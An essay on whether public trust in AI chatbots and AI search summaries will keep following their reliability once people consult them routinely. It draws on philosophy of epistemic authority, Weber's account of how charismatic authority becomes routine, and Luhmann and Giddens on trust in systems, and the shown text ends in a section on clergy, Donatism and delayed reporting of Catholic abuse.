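# Whether public trust in AI advisers will follow their reliability once relying on them is routine

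## What it means for trust to follow reliability

An AI adviser is an AI system that people ask for information, judgement or recommendations. Chatbots are the most familiar kind, but the AI summaries above search results also count. People now bring these systems questions they once took to a doctor, a reference book or a well-informed friend. The Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, about double the share in summer 2023.

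Once people routinely consult AI advisers, their trust could keep rising and falling with how often the advisers are right, or it could settle at some level and stay there even if the advisers' reliability changes. The same question arose with clergy, physicians, encyclopaedias and credit-rating agencies, and the outcome was not always the same. AI advisers add a complication because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a physician's skill changes over years. The chatbot's answers may then get better or worse while its name, screen and confident tone stay the same.

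### Trust, reliance and deference

Reliability is how often an adviser is right on a given kind of question at a given time. A chatbot can be excellent on grammar and poor on tax law, and its reliability may change from one year to the next. Trust is a person's expectation that the adviser will be right, whether or not they act on its advice. Reliance is acting on the advice or adopting it as one's own belief.

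The trust people report in AI does not always match how much they rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research that found mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. Others call AI untrustworthy but still change their minds on its advice. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements about as much after advice from either.

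Both patterns can be reasonable. Someone who would get 40% of a set of questions right alone does well to follow an adviser they expect to be right 60% of the time. Someone who expects an adviser to be right 95% of the time may still hold back when a mistake would be ruinous, or when checking takes almost no effort. For this reason Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, warns against concluding from use alone that trust is well calibrated. The survey defines over-reliance as following an AI system despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-reliance as rejecting a useful one despite credible evidence that it works, so identifying either requires knowing how good the system is.

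Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. They argue that trust between people involves good will or a response to obligations, and that software has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people still treat AI as something they can trust, and that "I trust the AI" sounds natural to them in a way that "I trust the moon" does not. Defining trust as only the expectation that an adviser will be right avoids this dispute, but it leaves out the moral side of trust that Everett and colleagues also describe, which concerns whether a system seems sincere and well-intentioned.

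Calibrated trust matches an adviser's reliability and changes when that reliability changes. Deference means accepting advice because of who or what gives it, and no longer responding to how well the advice performs. If anything keeps calibrated trust from turning into deference, it is feedback, meaning information from a source other than the adviser about whether the advice was right.

### Three tests

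Let r be the share of questions of one kind that an adviser answers correctly, and let T be the share that a user expects it to answer correctly. There are then three separate things to ask about the user's trust:

- Level: is T close to r?
- Responsiveness: when r moves, does T move in the same direction and by about as much?
- Discrimination: where r differs between kinds of question, does T differ too?

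Suppose an adviser starts out answering 80% of questions about household repairs correctly. Its makers improve it to 95%, and a later update brings it down to 85%. Ruth trusts it more after the first change and less after the second. Paul decided early on that the adviser was excellent, and has expected 95% accuracy ever since.

| Period | r | Ruth's T | Paul's T | Mistakes per 100 answers: Paul expects | Mistakes per 100 answers: Paul gets |
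| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 80% | 80% | 95% | 5 | 20 |
| After the improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| After the later update | 85% | 85% | 95% | 5 | 15 |

In the middle period Ruth and Paul both say they trust the adviser 95%, so asking them would reveal no difference, and both pass the test of level. But Paul's number is correct because the adviser's reliability happened to rise to 95%. When r falls by ten points, Ruth's T falls by ten and Paul's stays the same, so Paul now gets three times as many bad answers as he expects. Irlenbusch cites an account by Jacovi and colleagues on which a person's trust should be causally connected to how trustworthy the system really is. Paul's trust lacks this connection, because nothing about the adviser's performance causes him to expect 95%.

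Trust that has hardened no longer responds to changes in reliability. High trust is not a sign of hardening, since Ruth's trust in the middle period is as high as Paul's and hasn't hardened. Trust can also harden at a low level. A third user who caught the adviser in a silly mistake in its first week, and has expected 50% reliability ever since, fails the same test as Paul and misses a good deal of sound advice. A survey taken at one moment therefore cannot show hardening. A researcher has to track trust while reliability changes, or change the reliability in an experiment.

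Trust can fail the discrimination test even when it appears to pass the other two. An adviser might be right on 98% of unit conversions and 72% of questions about tax rules, while a user who asks equal numbers of each expects 85% accuracy on both. The user is right about the average, but on tax questions, where mistakes cost money, the user expects 15 wrong answers in a hundred and gets 28.

Ruth is an idealised figure, because nobody can observe r directly. Say she checks 20 answers after the later update. She would expect one mistake if r were 95% and three if it were 85%. But even at 85%, there is about an 18% chance that she sees one mistake or none and concludes that nothing has changed. A conscientious user's trust therefore follows reliability with a delay and some error. A user who gets no feedback can follow it only by luck or by taking someone else's word.

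### Depending on people one cannot check

Ruth's case is easier than most because she can see whether the mended tap still drips. On many questions, the person asking cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even afterwards. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is the normal condition of anyone who lives in a complex society. For example, most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have not done the research and could not do it. Many could not judge the studies, and some would not understand them. But they can have good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons. Hardwig thinks that is enough to make their belief rational, because otherwise we would have to conclude that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

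Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took perhaps 50 person-years and collecting the data another 50, and then five groups divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Most theorists would not have been competent to run the experiment, and the authors were all experimentalists, none of whom could have made the changes to theory that the experiment might require.

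Checking an expert's claim does not make a layperson independent, because it means asking other experts. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. The exceptions concern the expert's motives, and a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can discover the bias by testing the argument itself.

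Hardwig's argument applies only partly to AI advisers. His layperson trusts the expert because the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. A person reading a chatbot's answer often can't tell what inquiry produced it, or whether there was one. They then need another reason to trust the answer, and the obvious candidate is how earlier answers turned out.

### What a novice can go on

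Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig was too quick to call this dependence blind, and asked how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. Today, these might be a chatbot and a pharmacist who disagree about a dose. The paper lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, credentials and ratings from people qualified to judge experts, interests and biases, and track records.

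Arguments are of limited help to a novice deciding which expert to trust. Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and may reasonably take this as a sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. Such replies from a chatbot are almost worthless as a sign of knowledge, because chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right.

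Numbers can mislead as well, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y stand for two experts each asserting it. One expert's word should shift a novice's belief according to the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H),

that is, how much likelier the expert is to assert H when it is true than when it is false. With two experts the ratio becomes

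[P(X | H) × P(Y | X, H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, not H)].

If the second expert repeats the first, the two Y terms are equal and cancel, so the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose each expert asserts H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the novice starts at even odds. Hearing one expert assert H raises the novice's confidence in it to 80%. A second expert who agrees after looking into the matter independently raises it to about 94%, but one who echoes the first leaves it at 80%. Even a second expert who doesn't always follow the first adds nothing by agreeing if they are just as likely to go along when H is false as when it is true. Someone who puts the same question to two chatbots may well be in this position, if both learned from much the same text or found the same web page.

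Credentials depend on the agreement of other experts, so they have the same weakness. Evidence about experts' interests is often easier to find and can be informative. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

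That leaves track records, which Goldman considers perhaps the best source. He argues that novices can use them even if they can't judge an expert's answer when it is given, because a question that is too hard for them at one time can be easy at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such answers right can infer that the person is an expert, since lucky guessing is unlikely when there were thousands of possible answers. A novice can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. Once a few experts have passed this kind of test, their opinions of the people they train or assess also count as evidence.

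Goldman calls the overall result "decidedly mixed". Jurors, for example, cannot look up the past record of the expert witnesses in front of them. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably decide which expert to believe. Still, the track record is the only item on Goldman's list that bears directly on r, and it is also the one that depends most on feedback. If nobody compares an adviser's answers with the outcomes, novices have no track record they can use, however many questions the adviser has answered.

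### The case for following an authority completely

Hardwig says that laypeople should defer to experts, and Goldman says how they might pick one, but neither settles how far to defer. The strongest case for complete deference comes from Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book adapted a theory of political authority by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, restates the book's central claim, the pre-emption thesis, which holds that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons on the matter rather than being added to them. People are justified in treating someone as an authority when they carefully judge for themselves that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out alone. Zagzebski allows that an authority can be a device such as satellite navigation,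 and Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, notes that thermometers qualify too.

Part of the case for matching trust to reliability is arithmetic. If a user answering yes-or-no questions alone is right 70% of the time, an adviser is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then on average they will both be right on 63 questions out of 100 and both be wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. A user who always follows the adviser will get 90 right. A user who overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no way of telling when it is wrong, will get 80 right, ten fewer, even though weighing one's own opinion against the adviser's feels responsible.

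The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that people have a third option, suspending judgement, and that doing so when they disagree with the expert at least guards against error. Zagzebski answers that the authority can also suspend judgement, and that people do best to believe when it believes and suspend judgement when it does. This works less well for a chatbot that guesses than for an authority that says when a question is open.

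Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers a different argument for the same view. An expert has normally already weighed whatever the layperson knows about the subject, so a layperson who adds it again counts it twice. One of Grundmann's conditions is that the layperson has no reason to think they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks. People who consult AI advisers often hold such evidence, because they know things about their own symptoms, house or finances that they never typed in.

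Full reliance helps only while the adviser is more accurate than the user. If the adviser in the example slipped from 90% to 60%, a user who always followed it would score 60%, below the 70% they could manage alone. Zagzebski's view is consistent with this, because users judge for themselves whether someone is an authority and can withdraw that judgement. Zagzebski writes that a member of the Catholic Church may conclude on reflection that the Church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching, but that reaching this conclusion very often would weaken their trust in the Church generally.

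It is less clear what grounds a user may have for withdrawing trust. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and surely a patient may stop treating that doctor as an authority. Grundmann replies that if the doctor's word leaves the patient's own medical opinions with no evidential weight, those opinions cannot count against the doctor, however outrageous the advice seems. The patient is like someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the objects in front of them. After that, no number of vivid red impressions is evidence that the objects are red. According to Grundmann, the patient may instead use evidence from outside the expert's field, such as what other doctors say, or plain logic. Jennifer Lackey, the main critic of the pre-emption view, takes the pill case as a reason to reject the view altogether, and in *Preemption and the Problem of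 the Predatory Expert* adds the case of experts who prey on the people they advise.

These views disagree less than they seem to, because all of them let bad performance count in some way. Even Grundmann's restriction would allow Goldman's visible outcomes as evidence, since seeing that a patient has recovered takes no medical training. Following an adviser on every question is compatible with calibrated trust if the person still keeps track of whether the adviser deserves to be followed. Deference, meaning acceptance that no longer responds to performance, begins when nobody keeps track of this.

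Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to AI and argues against pre-emption. Lange holds that an AI system's output should count heavily among a user's reasons without replacing them, and that users have to keep assessing the system's reliability. They should follow a proven system by default, but hold back in four situations: when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, and when the user knows something the system probably did not consider. The first restates the test of discrimination, and the second is close to responsiveness. Lange concedes that few current systems make this easy. They rarely show the hesitation or self-doubt that reveals when a human expert is struggling, and many give users no way to notice that something has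 gone wrong.

The arithmetic gives some support to Lange's wish to keep users thinking. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, the user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it on 34 questions in 100. If the adviser's accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree on 46. A user who still works out an answer before asking would therefore have a warning that something had changed, even without outside feedback, while a user who has stopped forming their own opinions would not. The warning would be noisy, and it would not show whether the adviser or the user had got worse.

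## How authority becomes routine: Weber and later sociologists

While philosophers such as Lange and Zagzebski ask when people ought to follow an authority, sociologists have asked why people keep following one, and whether their reasons change once this becomes a habit. Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of German sociology, gave the answer that later writers have built on. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defines the relation he studied as the probability that a particular group will obey a particular command. People may obey out of habit, affection or self-interest, but Weber thought that even together these motives were too weak to support a system of authority for long. He thought the people in charge therefore always try to cultivate the belief that they have a right to obedience.

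### Three kinds of legitimate authority

Weber sorted authority into three types by why people accept this right. Under legal authority, people obey an official because rules give the office the power to issue certain orders, and they obey only within the limits of that power. A tax inspector can demand a shop's accounts but cannot tell the owner whom to marry. Under traditional authority, people obey whoever holds a position recognised by customs they consider sacred, such as a patriarch or a village chief. Under charismatic authority, they obey out of devotion to someone they regard as having extraordinary powers or an exemplary character. Weber's examples include prophets, war heroes, shamans and people with a reputation for healing or legal wisdom.

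A leader counts as charismatic if followers believe in the leader's powers, whether or not those powers are real. Smith (2013), in *Charisma disenchanted*, makes this point against writers who treat charisma as personal magnetism. Smith reads Weber as saying that charisma is a status that comes from followers' recognition, and that leaders can never be sure of keeping their followers' loyalty.

Weber did not expect any of the types to occur in pure form. A family may follow its doctor's orders because the state has licensed her, because the family has always done what doctors say, and because she once cured a neighbour everyone else had given up on. Talcott Parsons (1947) points out in the introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that legal and traditional authority suit a permanent social order, while a charismatic leader is always in some sense a revolutionary.

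### How charisma turns into an office

Charismatic leaders have to keep proving themselves. Followers recognize a leader because of a sign, which Weber says was originally always a miracle. If the leader goes long without success, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, the leader's authority is likely to disappear. Germanic peoples sometimes rejected their kings with scorn. In China, where the throne passed by inheritance, a defeat, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even to abdicate, because subjects took it as a sign that he was not the legitimate "Son of Heaven".

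Charismatic authority looks the closest of Weber's three types to calibrated trust, since failure alone can end it. But an emperor cannot prevent a drought, so the weather told his subjects nothing about how well he governed. If they judged him by it, their trust would have risen and fallen even if his abilities had not changed. Weber adds that charismatic leaders treat recognition as a duty and regard people who withhold it as delinquent, which gives followers a reason to suppress some of their doubts.

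Authority of this kind cannot last in its original form. Schnepel's *Max Weber's Theory of Charisma and Its Applicability to Anthropological Research* describes how Weber thought it changes. The followers want their community to continue, and the leader's helpers want this even more. At first the helpers may live on gifts or booty, but in the long run most want their calling to provide a secure position and a regular income. Once their livelihoods depend on the authority, they also have a motive to protect it from tests it might fail.

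The problem becomes acute when the leader dies, because the successor may have no miracles to show. Schnepel distinguishes three solutions in Weber's work. The leader or the staff can designate a successor, whom the community then accepts. The special powers can pass down a family line. They can also belong to an office, so that anyone acquires them by going through the right ceremony, such as an anointing or a coronation. Even a search for a gifted successor can come to follow rules. When a Dalai Lama dies, monks look for a child with certain signs of being his reincarnation, and the child's legitimacy depends on the accepted way of reading the signs.

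Where powers pass by inheritance or office, the new holder may have no extraordinary qualities. People then ask whether the holder gained the position in the proper way, rather than what the holder can do. The Catholic Church even teaches that a sacrament is valid whatever the merits of the priest. Weber called the whole process *Veralltäglichung*, literally "every-day-ification", which English translators render as routinisation.

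Making authority routine does not always remove the need for proof. The Chinese emperors inherited their position and still had to answer for disasters. Legal authority also tests people. Parsons notes that officials in a bureaucracy, as Weber describes it, typically qualify for their posts by technical competence, which may involve an examination, and that their superiors can promote, demote or dismiss them. These officials may have to prove a good deal to examiners, though nothing to the public. A patient who trusts a licensed surgeon relies on a test that somebody else carried out, and this trust will follow the surgeon's skill only if the licensing body does its job.

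### Commands and advice

An AI adviser doesn't give orders, so Weber would not have counted its influence as authority. He expressly excludes influence that comes from being better at something, such as discussion. A large bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel, but by his definition it has authority over them only if they would probably obey its orders, whatever the content. Weber concedes that the line between authority and other influence is often hard to draw in practice, and the healers and legal sages he lists as charismatic figures must have spent much of their time giving advice.

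Weber's definition of obedience is the part of his theory that applies best to AI advisers. For Weber, people obey when they act on a command because it is a command, regardless of what they think of its content. Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis has the same structure. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer because the chatbot gave it does something similar, but without receiving an order.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people come to defer to chatbots, calls this kind of standing "epistemic authority". Its standard example is a clinician, whom patients trust because of training and experience. Many people also let a calculator's result replace their own working, and they now treat generative AI similarly when they ask it to compile material from the internet, reword emails, summarise patient consultations or assess job applications. How much feedback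 users get depends heavily on the task. The writer of an email can see at once whether the new wording is better, but an employer who rejects an applicant on an AI's recommendation almost never finds out how that person would have done in the job.

Weber's account fits advice less well in other respects. Unlike a command such as "close the gate," which may be foolish or unjust, advice can be false. Events may show that it was, giving people a reason to revise their trust in the adviser, while obedience to a commander has no such test. A chatbot's user also normally has no duty to believe it and faces no penalty for ignoring it, but an employer can change that. If a hospital required its doctors to justify in writing every departure from an AI system's recommendation, it would be backing the advice with a command, and Weber's scheme would apply almost unchanged.

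### From trusting people to trusting systems

Routinisation moves authority from a person to an office or a set of rules. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) described a related change in trust. People in modern societies depend on money, courts, science and medicine without knowing most of those who run them, so they have to trust the system as well as particular people. *Trust and Confidence* (Morgner, 2013) explains how these two kinds of trust differ. Trust between two people grows slowly, through small signs they give each other, and a single wrong can quickly undermine it. Trust in a system grows out of continuing evidence that it works. This trust forms faster, survives individual disappointments and is harder to turn into distrust, partly because it is unclear what would show that, say, the economy no longer worked.

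In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (1988) later called this attitude confidence and reserved the word "trust" for cases in which people see that they have a choice. Someone buying a used car knows that it may turn out to be bad and that they could refuse it. Someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon does not consider the alternative, and is merely confident. Both attitudes are trust in the broader sense of expecting things to turn out well, but the two people react differently when things go badly. The car buyer has to consider that the choice was a mistake and may regret it, while the confident person blames somebody or something else.

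Confidence and trust can each turn into the other. Elections turn some of the public's confidence in politics into trust, and Luhmann thinks it turns back into confidence when people conclude that their votes change nothing. This matters because someone who regrets a choice has a reason to choose differently next time, while someone who never saw a choice can be angry about a failure and carry on as before. Luhmann also warns that both confidence and trust can collapse suddenly, for example when people learn that scientists have falsified data. If people overlook a hundred small errors and then stop believing anything after one scandal, their trust doesn't match reliability before or after the scandal.

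The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that Luhmann had tied trust too closely to conscious decisions. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he treats trust as more of a continuous state and focuses mainly on what he calls expert systems. By this he means the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings, not the computer programs of that name. A person climbing the stairs at home relies on architects and builders they have never met, and on building methods they know little about.

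Giddens gives several reasons for this trust. School science teaches children to respect technical knowledge long before it introduces them to anything contentious. Regulators license machines and oversee manufacturers. People also know from experience that expert systems generally work. And they often have little alternative. Someone who objects to fluoride, for example, can buy bottled water but would find it very hard to give up piped water altogether. Of these reasons, only experience gives the public direct feedback on reliability, though regulators may supply some on its behalf. Trust based mainly on schooling or the lack of alternatives could easily survive a decline in the system's reliability.

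Most people meet an expert system only at what Giddens calls its access points, where they deal with someone who represents it, such as a judge, a doctor or a flight attendant. They cannot assess the knowledge behind the system, so they go by the representative's manner. Giddens suggests that flight attendants' calm cheerfulness probably reassures passengers as much as any statistics about air safety. If this conjecture is right, passengers are taking comfort from a manner that would be much the same on a badly maintained aircraft.

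Experts also keep much of their work out of sight. Patients would probably trust a hospital less if they knew about all the mistakes on its wards. But a system can also lose trust at its access points, where people deal with its experts. In Giddens's examples, a householder whose heating engineers keep failing learns to do the repairs herself, and an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice moves what is left into a credit account. Both can see the result for themselves and have an alternative.

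A chatbot's window is an access point without a human representative. Giddens thought that such representatives remind people that the system is run by fallible humans, and a chatbot gives much less of a reminder. In *Facework*, Kroeger (2017) develops Giddens's idea and considers how much of a representative's conduct comes from the institution and how much from the individual. A chatbot's maker can set its manner in every conversation at once, and there is no human representative whose fear might show, as a flight attendant's might.

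*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this worry further. It uses "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces checking whether something is true, and argues that the condition persists even when the answers are accurate. This fairly describes users who judge by manner alone. But the paper also holds that a language model cannot deserve trust, because it has no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. That goes too far if trust means expecting correct answers. People can find out how often a thermometer is right even though it cannot test its own readings. Many chatbots can also now look something up or run a calculation before they answer.

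### AI advisers: from demonstrations to default

The recent history of AI advisers resembles Weber's sequence in some ways. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people shared the poems, computer programs and exam answers it produced, much as followers pass on reports of a miracle. Weber's pure form of charisma belongs to individuals, but Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, finds a more complex and not only personal idea of charisma in his writings as a whole. If Smith is right that charisma comes from followers' recognition, a machine can have it once enough people treat it as extraordinary.

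Impressive demonstrations are poor evidence of reliability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five questions and shows their friends the best answer. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 99%. If it is right only 20% of the time, the chance is still 67%. The friends learn that the chatbot can answer such a question, but hardly anything about how often it does. Trust formed this way may be too high even before relying on the chatbot becomes routine.

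The everyday stage begins when people no longer have to seek the adviser out. Google now places AI summaries above its ordinary search results, and Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and Outlook. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes what users lose when one answer replaces a list of sources. A page of ranked links shows competing views and where each comes from, which encourages readers, however imperfectly, to compare them. A conversational system searches, filters and explains, then presents a single synthesis, and users who treat it as an oracle also rely on it to select which sources to believe.

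In Luhmann's terms, showing AI answers by default turns trust, which involves choosing to rely on something, into confidence. A person who compares two chatbots, subscribes to one and then gets bad advice may regret the choice. But someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a results page probably never decided to consult an AI system, and may blame a mistake on "the internet".

Some people also have an interest in making the arrangement permanent, including the companies' staff and investors, software firms that build on the models, and office workers who have reorganised their jobs around them. Some users will have let their own skills lapse and would find it hard to go back. Many people would therefore be worse off if trust in AI fell, whatever the reason, though this doesn't show that the trust is undeserved.

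In other respects the comparison is weak. Weber's charismatic leader disdains a regular income, while OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions within about three months of its release. AI companies also keep releasing new models and demonstrating what they can do, so excitement and routine exist side by side. This would not have surprised Weber, who, according to Schnepel, did not place the types of authority in a single historical sequence and expected charismatic breakthroughs to recur.

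### New models under an old name

Followers know they need a successor when a charismatic leader dies, but users may not notice when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot. Weber's solutions to the succession problem still have counterparts here. A company that announces a new model as the replacement for the old one is designating an heir. A version number works like a family name because it leads people to expect of the new model what they admired in its predecessor. The product name works like an office, because "ChatGPT" remains the same while one model after another fills the position.

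Trust in one model therefore passes to the next model under the same name, and the better established the name is, the longer that trust takes to correct. Suppose a user has checked 200 answers from a chatbot and found 180 (90%) right. The company then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 80% of the time. The user doesn't know about the switch and keeps a single score. After the user checks 50 answers from the new model and finds about 40 right, the score is 220 out of 250, or 88%. After 200 checked answers from the new model, it would still be about 85%, five points too high. A user who knew about the switch could start a new count and have a rough estimate of the new model's accuracy after the first 50.

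Inherited trust can also be too low. If the new model were right 98% of the time, the same user's score after 50 more answers would be about 92%, and they would still doubt some answers they could safely accept.

People sometimes notice a succession. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, and so many users complained that the company soon gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. But many of those who complained missed GPT-4o's warmth. They had noticed a change of manner at the access point, which is easier to detect than a change in accuracy.

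Something like Parsons's examinations could tie an AI model's position to its performance, even if ordinary users never check an answer. AI companies run such tests before release, and outside organisations publish models' scores on standard sets of questions. But the tests will help users' trust follow reliability only if they resemble the questions users ask and users hear about worse results.

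### Authority that coexists with blame

*Charismatic machines* (Barisione, 2026) applies Weber's concept to generative AI, together with ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. It examines what Barisione calls epistemic power, the capacity to shape what people collectively find credible and to confer legitimacy on knowledge. Barisione argues that AI systems acquire authority both by convincingly appearing to understand when they do not and from the fact that they are not human. People misperceive them as both human-like and superhuman, so a chatbot can get credit for sounding like a considerate person and for seeming to know more than any person could.

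Barisione considers this authority structurally unstable because people also blame the same systems when they perceive manipulation, bias or deception in them. Credit and blame circulate through what Barisione calls a circuit of attribution, made up of the models, their interfaces, the surrounding infrastructure, the users and the wider social setting. This helps explain how people can complain about AI and keep consulting it.

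Trust in AI advisers can be unstable without tracking their reliability. Accusations of manipulation, bias and deception mostly concern motives or fairness, so an adviser could become less accurate without attracting any of them, and an accurate adviser could lose people's trust because they suspect its owner. A mistake lowers trust in the adviser itself only if people attribute the mistake to the adviser and remember it the next time they ask. Users who think they phrased the question badly will trust the chatbot as much as before. Just as believers can condemn a bad priest without doubting the priesthood, users who blame a particular model may expect its successor to fix the problem.

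### Two predictions

These theories can support opposite expectations about what happens when people consult AI advisers every day. Weber's account of office suggests that trust stops depending on performance once reliance is routine. On this view, users come to rely on a familiar name, the people who profit from it help protect its standing, and individual failures do it little harm. This is more likely when an adviser is the default option, because people who see no alternative have little reason to track how often it is right.

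Routine use might instead supply the experience that corrects trust. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day will see more of its mistakes in a month than an occasional user sees in a year. Giddens allows that confidence in expert systems rests partly on experience that they work, and Morgner describes trust in systems as growing out of continuing feedback. If that feedback is good enough, habitual users should be the best judges of what an adviser can do. The two predictions differ on what regular users will do in at least three situations:

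| Situation | If routine detaches trust from performance | If routine use corrects trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability falls but the name stays the same | Their trust stays about where it was | Their trust falls after a delay |
| Reliability differs between kinds of question | They expect similar accuracy on all of them | They learn which answers to doubt |
| A more reliable adviser becomes available | They stay with the familiar one, a case of trust lock-in if their early trust was undeserved | They move to the better one once they have tried it |

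High trust among heavy users would not show whether trust follows reliability, since people who already trust an adviser are likely to use it more. Researchers can track trust as an adviser's reliability changes, and they can also compare kinds of advice that give users different amounts of feedback. If experience corrects trust, then trust in a weather forecast, which anyone can check the next day, should behave quite differently from trust in a promise about the next life.

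## Clergy: trust in an office whose failures were hidden

Baptism is a sacrament, a rite through which the Church believes God gives grace, and nobody can check the next day whether it has worked. Christians in Roman North Africa argued for more than a century about whether a sacrament's validity depends on the conduct of the clergy who give it. During the emperor Diocletian's persecution in the early fourth century, officials ordered Christians to hand over their scriptures, and some clergy complied. In 311 a man accused of having done so consecrated a new bishop of Carthage. Opponents chose their own bishop, and their movement became known as Donatism after his successor, Donatus. The Donatists held that clergy who had betrayed the faith could no longer give valid sacraments.

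### A sacrament that works whoever performs it

The Donatists made a priest's authority depend on his conduct, which sounds much like calibrated trust. Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, argued around 400 that laypeople could not apply such a rule. Petilian, a Donatist bishop, had written that the conscience of the person giving baptism cleanses the person receiving it. Augustine replied that nobody can see another person's conscience. If baptism depended on it, people could never be certain that they had been baptised, and their salvation would depend on something they could not check.

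Augustine also considered what should happen when a priest's secret life comes to light. If his baptisms were never valid, everyone he baptised needs to be baptised again. The Donatists did not apply this rule consistently. They condemned two of their own bishops and later took them back, without rebaptising the people those bishops had baptised in the meantime.

Petilian might have answered that a hidden sin does no harm, because Christ steps in when the person being baptised doesn't know about it. Augustine pointed out that people ought then to hope for a secretly wicked priest, since they would be baptised by Christ rather than by a merely good man. He therefore concluded that Christ always gives the grace, whatever the priest is like.

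The Catholic Church still teaches that Christ's power acts in a sacrament "independently of the personal holiness of the minister", according to the Catechism on the Vatican's website. The priest must celebrate the rite as the Church intends, and how much good it does depends partly on the person receiving it.

The doctrine solved a practical problem, because laypeople could not tell whether a priest was good but could usually tell whether he held the office and had performed the rite. Civil marriage works in much the same way, since a couple stay married even if their registrar goes to prison for fraud. The doctrine also allowed the Church to survive the exposure of bad priests, and it is an unusually explicit case of Weber's routinisation. But it left believers with nothing that could count against a sacrament, since a priest's crimes do not affect its validity and nobody can observe whether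 it conferred grace.

In his reply to Petilian, Augustine has the believer put faith only in God, and none in "the minister by whose hands I am baptized". He applied the same reasoning to preaching, and thought Christians should listen to God's word even from a man who did not practise it. The argument does not imply that such a man is safe to leave with children, or that a bishop who vouches for him is telling the truth. Events can prove people wrong about both, provided that somebody tells them what happened.

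### Decades between the abuse and the news

For a long time, hardly anybody in the United States knew how many Catholic priests had been accused of sexually abusing minors. After a national scandal in 2002, the country's Catholic bishops paid researchers at John Jay College of Criminal Justice to count allegations of abuse since 1950. The researchers relied on Church files, which dioceses and religious orders summarised for them on anonymised forms. They found allegations by 10,667 people against 4,392 priests, about 4% of those who had served in that period.

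Measured by the year in which the alleged abuse began, the peak came in 1970. Some abuse went on for years, and once the researchers allowed for this, the peak moved to 1980 and the 1970s became the worst decade. Accusers made fewer than 13% of the allegations in the year the abuse began, and more than 25% over 30 years later. A chapter of the same study, *Reporting of Allegations of Sexual Abuse*, has counts by decade that make the delay easy to see:

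| Period | Cases of alleged abuse that began | Allegations the Church received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | 939 | 53 |
| 1960s | 2,533 | 190 |
| 1970s | 3,445 | 266 |
| 1980s | 2,074 | 1,146 |
| 1990 onwards | 603 | 8,555 |

About 6,900 cases had begun by the end of 1979, but the Church had received only 509 complaints by then, or roughly seven for every hundred cases, and ordinary Catholics knew of even fewer. The two columns do not cover exactly the same cases, because some files lack a date.

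Since 1977, Gallup has asked Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of the clergy. The share answering "high" or "very high" was greatest in 1985, at 67% (Swift, 2013, *Honesty and Ethics Rating of Clergy Slides to New Low*), about five years after the later of the two peaks in abuse. The comparison is rough because Gallup asks about "clergy" in general, which includes Protestant ministers, rabbis and imams as well as priests. Someone who knew all the facts in 1985 might also have rated the clergy highly, since about 96% of priests never faced an allegation.

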